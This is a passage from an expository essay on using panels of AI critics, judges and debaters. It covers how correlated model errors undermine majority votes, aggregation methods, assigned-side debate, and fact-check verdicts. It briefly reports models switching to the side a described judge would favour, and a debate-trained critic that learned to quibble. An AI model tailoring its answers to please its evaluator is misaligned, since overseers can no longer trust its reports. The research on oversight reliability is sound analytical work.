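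The effective number measures redundancy but doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three critics are each wrong 20% of the time and φ is 0.391 for every pair, so any two are wrong together 10.3% of the time. If the third critic is always wrong in those cases too, the majority is right 89.7% of the time, about the same as with independent errors. If the third critic is almost always right in those cases, the two wrong critics outvote it. Each pair does this on different questions, so the majority is right only 70.3% of the time, compared with 80% for a single critic. Finding the panel's accuracy therefore requires measuring it directly.

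### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli's judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, none of which is now among the strongest models. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose between two explanations of a situation. Each of these datasets supplied 1,000 items, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. For RewardBench, a fourth test, they chose the better of two responses.

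Kohli estimated how accurate the vote would have been if judges with the same individual error patterns had made their mistakes independently:

| Test | Effective votes | Vote of nine | Best single judge | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

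On the first three tests, the vote fell 8 to 22 points short of the estimate. It never clearly beat the best judge, though you need labelled answers to know which judge that is. On MNLI, the vote scored 4.5 points higher than the average of about 67.5% you would get by picking a judge at random.

On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them (90.9%). When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so unanimity is informative. But independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items, rather than 9.1%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and they gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these.

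Ambiguous questions don't seem to fully explain the correlation. People disagree about many of these items, and the majority label may be only a popular reading, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli's estimate for independent judges also allowed for difficulty by sorting items into three levels of human disagreement. This explained just 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, and using ten levels explained 13.5%. A question can be hard for models without dividing people, so a better measure of difficulty might explain more. The cause makes little difference to a user of the panel, because the vote is equally wrong either way.

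Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the sampling barely affected the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and cut the vote's accuracy to 69.2%, perhaps because similar reasoning leads them to similar mistakes.

### Different companies, same wrong answer

Larger collections of models show the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 20 that rated job applicants. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random.

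Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more wrong answers. So did accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. Panels of newer models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. Different brand names don't guarantee different errors either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

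Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* Accuracy ranged from 0.577 for Command R to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, but would have scored about 0.98 if the models had made their errors independently. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them picked the same wrong option.

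At least one model chose the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is very weak evidence, because each question had four options and at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. Some shared errors came from the test itself. Two of the hardest questions were about a document the models did not have, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

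Discussion between similar models doesn't restore independence. In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu proved that as the number of copies of one model in a debate grows, the chance that another round changes their favoured interpretation of the question approaches zero. They also proved that average final accuracy falls as more of the debaters share a misconception. They assume that other debaters' answers affect a response only by changing which interpretation seems most likely.

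Copies of a model can still make different random slips in a calculation, and a vote corrects these, as it did for arithmetic in the experiment by Choi and colleagues. But a false belief from training is likely to appear in every run.

### When two critics accept the same false claim

For two critics, one can calculate exactly how often a shared error escapes notice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define *false agreement* as the event that two models both accept the same false claim. The formula for its rate takes four steps:

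1. Consider only false claims. Let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts a claim and 0 if it does not, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. Their averages, p₁ and p₂, are the two models' error rates.
2. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement.
3. By the definition of covariance, that average equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of E₁ and E₂.
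4. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)).

The rate of false agreement is therefore

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Some examples show how they compare:

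| First model's error rate | Second model's error rate | ρ | Chance overlap | Extra overlap | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 25% | 0.26 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by less than two percentage points, and most of that gain is lost if the second model is slightly less accurate. Halving both models' error rates removes more than half of the false agreement.

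Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. For this comparison they used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one kind of probe, and 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them with another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much better than relying on the two models being from different families.

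Written answers may behave differently from probes, but evidence from them also suggests that using models from different companies helps only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 points more often on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points more often on HELM. In Kohli's panel on MNLI, φ was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest φ, at 0.60.

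### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, which is usually what the panel is supposed to find out. Gorbett and colleagues show that contradictions can reveal some of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each model about both separately. For example, they might pair "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the *consistency floor* because false agreement must be at least that common.

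Suppose two critics review 100 such pairs. On 10 of them, both critics accept the false claim, and on 6 of those 10, both also accept the true one. False agreement is then 10% and the floor is 6%. On the other 4 pairs, suppose both critics accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *flip*. Each critic's answers on a flipped pair are consistent, so there is no contradiction to find.

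No other analysis of the same answers would expose those flips. If both critics accept "the length check works" and reject "the length check can be bypassed" whether or not the check works, anything calculated from their answers alone will be the same in both cases.

On three datasets of reading-comprehension questions, sentence pairs and film reviews, typically 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The floor revealed 2–11%. These figures are for written answers, after correcting for the models' habit of answering "yes" too often. Without the correction, the floor would reveal a larger share of the shared errors, because a model that says yes to everything contradicts itself constantly. For the same reason, the floor reveals least when models answer consistently, which developers try to make them do.

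The guarantee also requires that the claims in each pair contradict each other. "The patch is safe" and "The patch needs more tests" can both be true, so two critics who accept both may be right.

Confidence can also help identify false claims that critics agree on. Gorbett and colleagues selected the tenth of jointly accepted claims on which the probes were closest to undecided. Of these, 23.2% were false, compared with 10.2% of a random selection. A panel with limited time for human review could start with such claims, though it would still miss false claims that both critics accept confidently.

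### Can a better rule make up for shared errors?

Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the MNLI score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, lowered that score to 70.7% but made up about a tenth of the shortfall on AlphaNLI. Giving less weight to judges whose errors overlapped made up 20.6% of the shortfall on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli leaves out this third method as unstable and concludes that reweighting recovers at most 11% of the shortfall and that no weighting scheme could do much better.

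Still, knowing about dependence can change a verdict. Suppose a patch is initially as likely to be exploitable as safe. Critic A is right 80% of the time and calls it exploitable, while B and C are each right 70% of the time and call it safe. If all three are independent, A's vote multiplies the odds that the patch is exploitable by 4, and B's and C's votes together divide them by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, so the patch is probably safe. If B and C always give the same answer, their votes count as one and divide the odds by only about 2.3, so the patch is probably exploitable.

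Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate such dependence from the votes. An *Ising model* gives each judge a tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a tendency to vote alike or differently. In one version, the pairwise tendencies can depend on the true answer, so the model can use the pattern of votes as evidence, which a weighted vote cannot do. If judges vote unanimously on toxic comments, whether rightly or wrongly, but split on harmless ones, a unanimous vote is a sign of toxicity even when that vote is "harmless".

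They also give a three-judge example in which assuming independence yields a 97% probability for one answer when the correct figure is 4%. It is an extreme case, since two of the judges are wrong more often than right. The results on real data are more useful. The six judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Ising model, same dependence for both answers | Ising model, dependence varies with the answer |
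|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Is a summary correct? | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These gains of 7 to 8 points over a weighted vote suggest that Kohli's conclusion is too pessimistic, at least for rules that use more than weights. But Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their models with votes, not with the best single judge, which often beat the vote in Kohli's tests. Their method also needed votes on 1,000 to 3,000 similar items to estimate the dependence, and a team reviewing one unusual patch would have no such record.

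Another approach, *confounder-aware* weighting, tries to estimate hidden influences that push several judges the same way, such as a shared bias toward long answers. Kohli reports that one such method, CARE, has cut aggregation errors by up to 25%. Kohli did not test it, but doubts that it can overcome the limit on the panel's information.

A debate also records how the speakers reached their answers, and a vote count leaves out this information. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when to overturn a majority. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions and split two to one on 686 of them. The minority was right in 175 of those, or 25.5%. The researchers trained a small conventional classifier on 22 features of each debate, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often others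 endorsed its reasoning.

The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly and 9 wrongly, which raised overall accuracy by 1.71 points. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it corrected 70 answers but overturned 94 correct ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. He, Qiao and colleagues attribute this loss to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. Their classifier uses eight features that GPT-4o supplies, but removing them reduced the gain by only 0.29 points.

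The gain of 1.71 points is probably too high. The researchers used labelled answers to choose a different threshold for each dataset, and one dataset had only 33 splits. With one threshold for all six datasets, the gain was 1.08 points. The classifier also acts only when a debater dissents, so it can't help when all three make the same mistake.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The model that writes the final verdict may receive several reports that come from one source. For example, three critics might all rely on the same faulty trace of the input path. If the model treats their reports as independent, it will be far too confident.

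*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured this with artificial problems that have an exact right answer. In each problem, two sources each issue three reports on whether a hidden fact is true, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how closely the reports from one source depended on each other, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always identical). The prompt included all of these details, so the models could in principle calculate the exact probability that the fact was true.

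The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source should count, in units of one independent report, and how much two of the models counted them:

| Dependence | Correct weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was as accurate as Opus. When the three reports were identical copies, Haiku counted them as about 2.9 reports instead of one. Starting from even odds, one report makes the fact 65% likely, while 2.9 reports make it about 86% likely. GPT-6 Luna, the fourth model, gave the reports too little weight. Opus and Sol used some reasoning before answering and Haiku and Luna did not, so the difference may come from the reasoning setting as much as from the models.

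The effective-votes formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two levels in the table, slightly above the correct weights. The formula describes an average over all outcomes, while the table covers only cases where all three reports agree.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. This is right for identical copies, but it discards evidence when the reports are partly independent. In the experiment, the models were told to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were fully independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction exactly, and their answers, almost perfect without it, were typically about 21 percentage points away from the correct probability. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing the instruction on each model before adopting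 it.

Opus and Sol did well because the prompt stated exactly how the reports depended on each other. Real panels rarely come with that information. If three critics run on one model, the final model would need both that fact and a record of how often their errors have overlapped.

### What a lack of conflict is worth

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the length check is flawed, and two critics each judge it wrongly 20% of the time, whether it is flawed or sound. The following table compares independent critics with critics whose errors have a correlation of 0.391:

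| | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| The check is flawed, and both critics call it sound | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| The check is flawed, and the critics disagree | 32.0% | 19.5% |
| Chance of a flaw once both critics have called the check sound | 5.9% | 12.7% |

The first two rows give percentages of flawed checks. The correlated critics disagree much less often but are individually no more accurate, so a team that judged panels by how rarely their critics conflict would choose the worse one. After one critic has called a check sound, the chance that it is flawed is 20%. Agreement from a second, independent critic would reduce that to 5.9%, while agreement from a correlated critic reduces it only to 12.7%, and agreement from an exact copy would leave it at 20%.

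When critics contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if their errors overlap heavily. A conflict is still a good reason to run a test, unless the speakers are debaters with assigned sides, who will disagree in any case. But many errors produce no conflict. With the probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested, disagreement exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate model's mistakes.

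Shared blind spots weaken every method that accepts a claim because nobody objects to it. The grounded extension starts by accepting all arguments that nothing attacks, and Batens treats undisputed claims as implicitly agreed. If all the critics miss the same objection, both methods accept the claim, and a panel that is allowed to answer "conflicting" won't give that answer either.

Shared errors also reduce how many agreed claims a system can safely join. Suppose the conjunction must be at least 80% likely. If errors were independent, 0.02% of Kohli's unanimous answers would be wrong, and the limit given earlier would allow a system to join 1,000 of them. The actual error rate is 9.1%, so the limit allows only two.

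A team can measure the overlap by giving the critics code with planted faults. If two critics each miss 40 of 200 planted faults, and 20 of those misses are the same, their false-agreement rate is 10% and the correlation is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.38. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the true overlap could be larger. For a claim that matters, the team can also use a check that does not depend on a model's judgement, such as running the code, which exposed the reviewers' unanimous mistake about OpenSSL.

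## Does a debater's claim express a position at all?

Shared errors make agreement less informative even if every critic reports its own assessment. Debaters raise a separate problem because the system often assigns them a side to argue. Here, a claim is *sincere* if it matches the answer the same model gives when it isn't assigned a side. Two copies of one model that misread the same line of code may both be sincere, but their errors are not independent. Assigning sides can make claims insincere even if the models come from different companies and make very different errors.

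Suppose a system runs one model twice on the patch, telling one copy to argue that an attacker can control the input (p) and the other to argue the opposite. Jaśkowski's minutes would list both p and not-p as somebody's opinion, but each entry would only record what a copy was told to argue. The first copy would have asserted p whether or not p was true, so its assertion is no evidence for p, though its argument may be. If the model can find an argument for p that survives checking 90% of the time when p is true and 60% of the time when p is false, a surviving argument multiplies the odds on p by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If a critic is free to take either side and is right 80% of the time, its assertion of p would multiply the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

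### Why two outputs contradict each other

An assigned role is only one possible reason for a contradiction. A system can often find the reason by changing one thing at a time:

| Source of the contradiction | How to detect it | What the system can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles | ask again without assigning a side | nothing from the conflict itself, only from the arguments |
| Random variation between samples | repeat the same prompt | the model is unsure about p |
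| Sensitivity to prompts | reword the question without changing its meaning | the question may be ambiguous, or the model's grasp of it weak |
| Real differences between models | see whether the conflict survives the other three checks | at least one model is wrong, so p is worth testing |

Random variation in a model's estimates can be large. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case five times, then sampled several probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Two copies of a model can therefore disagree because their reasoning diverged early on, so a system that measures a model's uncertainty should generate new reasoning for each sample.

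Wording also affects a model's answers, though less for strong models. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, as costs for two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept the bet, while the strongest showed little difference. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions, and had to drop 155 because at least one model answered a paraphrase differently. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) proposes broadening the check by asking related questions too. It calls a belief robust if the model's answers to them fit together, and brittle if the model has only memorised an isolated fact. For example, a critic that calls the length check sound should also correctly say what happens to a packet with a negative length.

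When a model changes its answer during a discussion, the other speakers may not be the cause. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) includes a control in which the model sees only its own previous answer and reconsiders it. Any change in that condition comes from reconsidering or from random variation.

Judges can have assigned positions too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the prompt told each model judge that it held a particular prior belief and should respond "authentically from this perspective". The prompt allowed the judge to change its mind for good reasons, but the initial split in such a panel reflects the experiment's design, so a system that reported it as a disagreement between reviewers would be misleading.

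### Arguing for and against the model's own answer

Carro and colleagues used the remaining 145 questions to test whether sincerity makes debaters more persuasive. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four debaters did better when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. But when GPT-5-chat compared the arguments a debater had made for each side, it usually preferred those against the debater's own answer. It rated these arguments clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more.

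Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and so produces more elaborate accounts, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. The judge's own views could explain the debaters' success more simply. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its rulings on average, across different pairs of debaters. If the judge tended to share the debaters' prior answers, the debaters would win more often on their own side even with slightly worse arguments. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's prior answers, so they cannot rule this out.

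Letting debaters choose a side does not guarantee sincerity either. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's prior answer, and the models then often chose the side the judge would favour. Without such a description, they rarely departed from their own answer.

These questions had no agreed right answers, so the study could not measure the judge's accuracy. Other experiments measured accuracy but did not compare sincere with insincere debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser, which tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. People also learned from debate when a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides.

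Comparing debate with a single adviser can make debate look better than it is if the adviser has to defend an answer it would not otherwise give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids this by letting the adviser defend its own answer and the critic agree or disagree. In the three pairs of models that benefited, adding the critic cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Debate can therefore help without assigned sides, but it is unclear whether assigning them makes judges more or less accurate.

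### Do models connect assertion with belief?

Calling a claim insincere makes sense only if the model has a fairly stable answer to compare it with. Smolin and Wilder tested this by asking models 16 related questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They tried to predict some of a model's responses from the others, using a single number for its degree of belief. This worked well for the strongest models, where one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together, but much less well for weak models. A system can therefore ask a strong debater for a probability outside the debate and record that number separately from the side the debater argued. Smolin and Wilder do not claim that this settles whether models really have beliefs.

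People normally take an assertion to express a belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both parts could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., October 2026) tested 12 models on 200 such sentences, said by a fictional speaker called Robin. Like people, the models generally found these sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions.

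The models also distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it out. When a teacher had asked Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, the models' acceptance of "but I don't believe that" rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 for an ordinary sentence. A debater with an assigned side is in much the same situation as Robin.

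Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what Robin would say in various situations. Most followed the rule that people assert what they believe, even against their evidence. If Robin had good evidence that a glass walkway was safe but believed it was not, they predicted she would say it was unsafe. But they applied this rule inconsistently when they had to infer Robin's situation from her words. Depending on the model family, models with reasoning on accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations in which, by their own predictions, she would never have said the sentence. Their written reasoning often mentioned Moore by name, which suggests that they recalled a rule about such sentences instead of working out what Robin believed.

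A model that summarises a debate has to make the same kind of inference, from what a debater said to what it would say without an assigned side. Labelling assigned sides in the summariser's prompt is therefore safer than expecting the model to allow for them. The study used short sentences about a fictional person, so it does not show how models summarise debates, or whether they assert only what they themselves believe.

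Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current language models cannot assert anything. On their account, an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing things, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. Some fine-tuned models may meet the first requirement, but they fail the second. People can still use a model to make assertions on their behalf. If a company publishes an AI panel's verdict, the verdict may count as the company's own assertion, which would make the company responsible for any false conjunction in it.

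### Does a model stay consistent within one debate?

Debaters with assigned sides can become more confident even when the other side has an equally good case. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate copies of themselves on six policy questions. After each of three speeches, each copy privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, although the two copies' chances should average 50%. In 35% of these debates, both copies ended above 75%. When the copies were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates still rose, but only to 57.1%.

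These are estimates of winning, so a copy could be confident of winning while thinking its side was wrong. The models are also old. Still, the copies had the same weights and had read nearly the same exchange, so their assigned sides probably explain much of the conflict between their estimates. Models without an assigned side can instead abandon correct answers, as in the discussions that ended in a vote. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) suggests measuring such changes simply, by comparing a model's answer to a question asked alone with its answer after a long exchange. The same comparison works for its actions.

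A debate system should store the time of each claim along with the speaker. If a critic asserts p in its first message, gives up p, and then asserts q in its last message, its position never includes "p and q".

### One believer with separate fragments

A sincere speaker can also hold beliefs that contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis gives an example from his own life in a 1982 paper. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, recalls believing three things about Princeton:

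1. Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
2. The nearby railway runs roughly north–south.
3. The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

Lewis's three beliefs cannot all be true, and he never believed all three together. His beliefs were divided into *fragments* that guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the first and third beliefs, and another the second and third. Lewis counts a statement as true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. Each of the three statements passes this test, but their conjunction does not.

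Lewis would allow all of classical logic within a fragment. Across fragments, only inferences from a single premise are safe, because two premises might come from fragments that disagree. Lewis used this to criticise reading Belnap's logic as a logic of inconsistent information, since Belnap's rule for "and" fails when the information is fragmented.

When Lewis noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest, which neither fragment had contained. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes the broader phenomenon as information being available for some purposes but not others. A model might similarly spot a bug when prompted as a critic but write the same bug when prompted as a programmer.

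### Are copies fragments of one speaker?

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, holds a language model's beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates, including the model itself, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the persona it adopts. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the conversation's thread, which can continue even if the system switches models. Keeling and Street (2026) focus on the character a model simulates.

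Beckmann and Butlin point out that attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text, carries much more information from one word to the next than the transcript records. Separate conversations have no such link, so claims can influence each other directly only within a run. This supports treating each run as a fragment.

Fragmentation also solves a problem with discussive logic, which has to count two contradictory runs of one model either as two reviewers or as one speaker whose position causes explosion. Lewis's approach allows one speaker with two fragments. If B and C are runs of the same model, the results for p, q and their combinations are the same as for two speakers, because the rule depends only on which claims occur together. Separate claims therefore still cannot be joined, but there is now one supporter instead of two, so "two critics think at least one safeguard has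 failed" becomes "one model thought so in both runs". How much the second run adds depends on how far the runs' errors overlap.

Conversely, what looks like one AI agent is often several instances of different models, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*, a paper on legal liability. A single "critic" may therefore have pooled claims from separate runs before the panel sees its report. The system needs to record which run produced each claim to avoid asserting conjunctions that no run supports, and which model produced it to avoid overstating agreement.

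A system can also try to bring the fragments together, as Lewis did. It could give B's trace of the input path and C's test of the length check to a fresh run and ask whether both safeguards fail. If the answer is yes, one output now supports "p and q". But that output comes from the same model, so it does not independently corroborate B and C.

The comparison with Lewis works for random variation and prompt sensitivity, where each run gives its own answer, but not for assigned sides. Lewis believed each statement about Princeton, whereas a debater told to argue for p may never give p as its own answer.

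### Why insincere debate can still be useful

The case for debate depends on three conditions: the opponent gains by exposing a false claim, the opponent can find the flaw, and the judge can check the objection. If all three hold, a claim that survives is more likely to be true, whether or not the debater is sincere and would say the same thing outside the debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the safety case for training honest AI through debate also requires assumptions about how training converges and how well it explores.

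Carro and colleagues object that belief matters to the central premise of debate, that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A debater that believes a false claim might defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the truth. This objection is strongest for moral questions like the ones they study, where there may be no step that a judge can test. In the patch example, a debater's belief that the length check works does not help it once an oversized packet gets past the check.

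The defence can cover pooled claims if each claim had its own debate that met the three conditions. Suppose one debate is decided for p and another for q, and such rulings are wrong at most 5% of the time. Then the chance that both claims are true is at least 90%, however the errors are related. The system can report "p and q" as its own conclusion from the two debates, even if no debater asserted both, as long as it does not attribute the joint claim to the debaters.

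A merged list of warnings usually fails the conditions. If B and C are rewarded only for finding faults, nobody has a reason to defend the input path or the length check, so it means little that p and q went unchallenged. Incentives also affect what critics report. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained to win debates learned to quibble, whereas the critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which were free to agree, approved wrong answers more often than they invented objections.

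Claims taken from a debate transcript may also be unreliable, because a ruling on the final answer does not test every step towards it. A copy of the same model may be a poor opponent even with every incentive to attack, since it may miss the same flaws.

An assigned debater's concessions are more informative than most of its other claims. If the debater assigned to defend the patch admits that outsiders can send input, its instructions do not explain the admission. The system should give that admission more weight than the same claim from the other side, though a debater may sometimes concede a minor point to make the rest of its case more convincing.

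## Should the verdict be allowed to say that the conflict is unresolved?

The methods described so far leave some conflicts unresolved. The critics have given their reasons, nobody has run the decisive test, and there is still evidence for p and evidence for not-p. The system can pick a side anyway or return a *non-directional verdict*, which takes neither side.

Fact-checkers use two verdicts for unresolved claims. "Not enough evidence" means that nothing on record settles the claim. "Conflicting" means substantial evidence both for and against it. If no critic has looked at the length check, the verdict on q (the check can be bypassed) is "not enough evidence", and the system should ask someone to look. If A and C found a way past the check, but B traced the same code and found none, the verdict is "conflicting". More reviews would probably add to both sides, but a decisive test could settle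 the matter.

The corresponding mistakes also have different remedies. If a judge takes a side without enough evidence, a better search might have justified its choice, but a better search can't help a judge that already has both sides and reports only one.

Both labels appear in *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 real claims drawn from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. The "conflicting" label applies to 6–8% of the claims, including cherry-picked claims, which are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

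### Judges that take a side anyway

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether AI judges use these labels when those labels are available. The test set contained 285 AVeriTeC claims: 150 labelled "conflicting", 35 "not enough evidence", 50 "supported" and 50 "refuted". Xu gave the judges the evidence that the human annotators had collected, so no judge could miss one side because of a poor search.

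One claim, labelled conflicting, was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu calls the error of taking a side on a claim with this label a *cherry-pick override*.

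The panel consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and decided by majority vote. It took a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, or 18.7%. Xu then tested four newer models as single judges, with their reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The table shows how often each took a side when the label called for neither:

| Judge | Conflicting claims, detailed prompt | Conflicting claims, neutral prompt | Claims without enough evidence, detailed prompt |
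|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

The detailed prompt strongly encouraged the judge to answer "conflicting". It listed four situations in which the label applies, included an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples, all with the answer "conflicting". The neutral prompt only named the four labels and briefly explained each. An intermediate version kept the definition and the instruction but dropped the list and the examples. It worked about as well as the full prompt for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but the override rate rose to 61.7% for gpt-oss-120b and 46.7% for Mistral Small 4.

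A designer who merely adds "conflicting" to a list of options should therefore expect judges to ignore it much of the time. The detailed prompt prevented 23 to 57 overrides per judge, but it probably also caused more false reports of conflict. By Xu's figures, judges wrongly called 2 to 15 more of the 100 one-sided claims "conflicting" under the detailed prompt than under the neutral one, although Xu's discussion describes this as a reduction.

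### Did the judges notice the conflict?

A judge might answer "supported" or "refuted" because it misread the evidence, or it might do so despite detecting the conflict. To find out which, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation that did not mention verdicts. Xu asked only whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required the judge to quote a passage for each.

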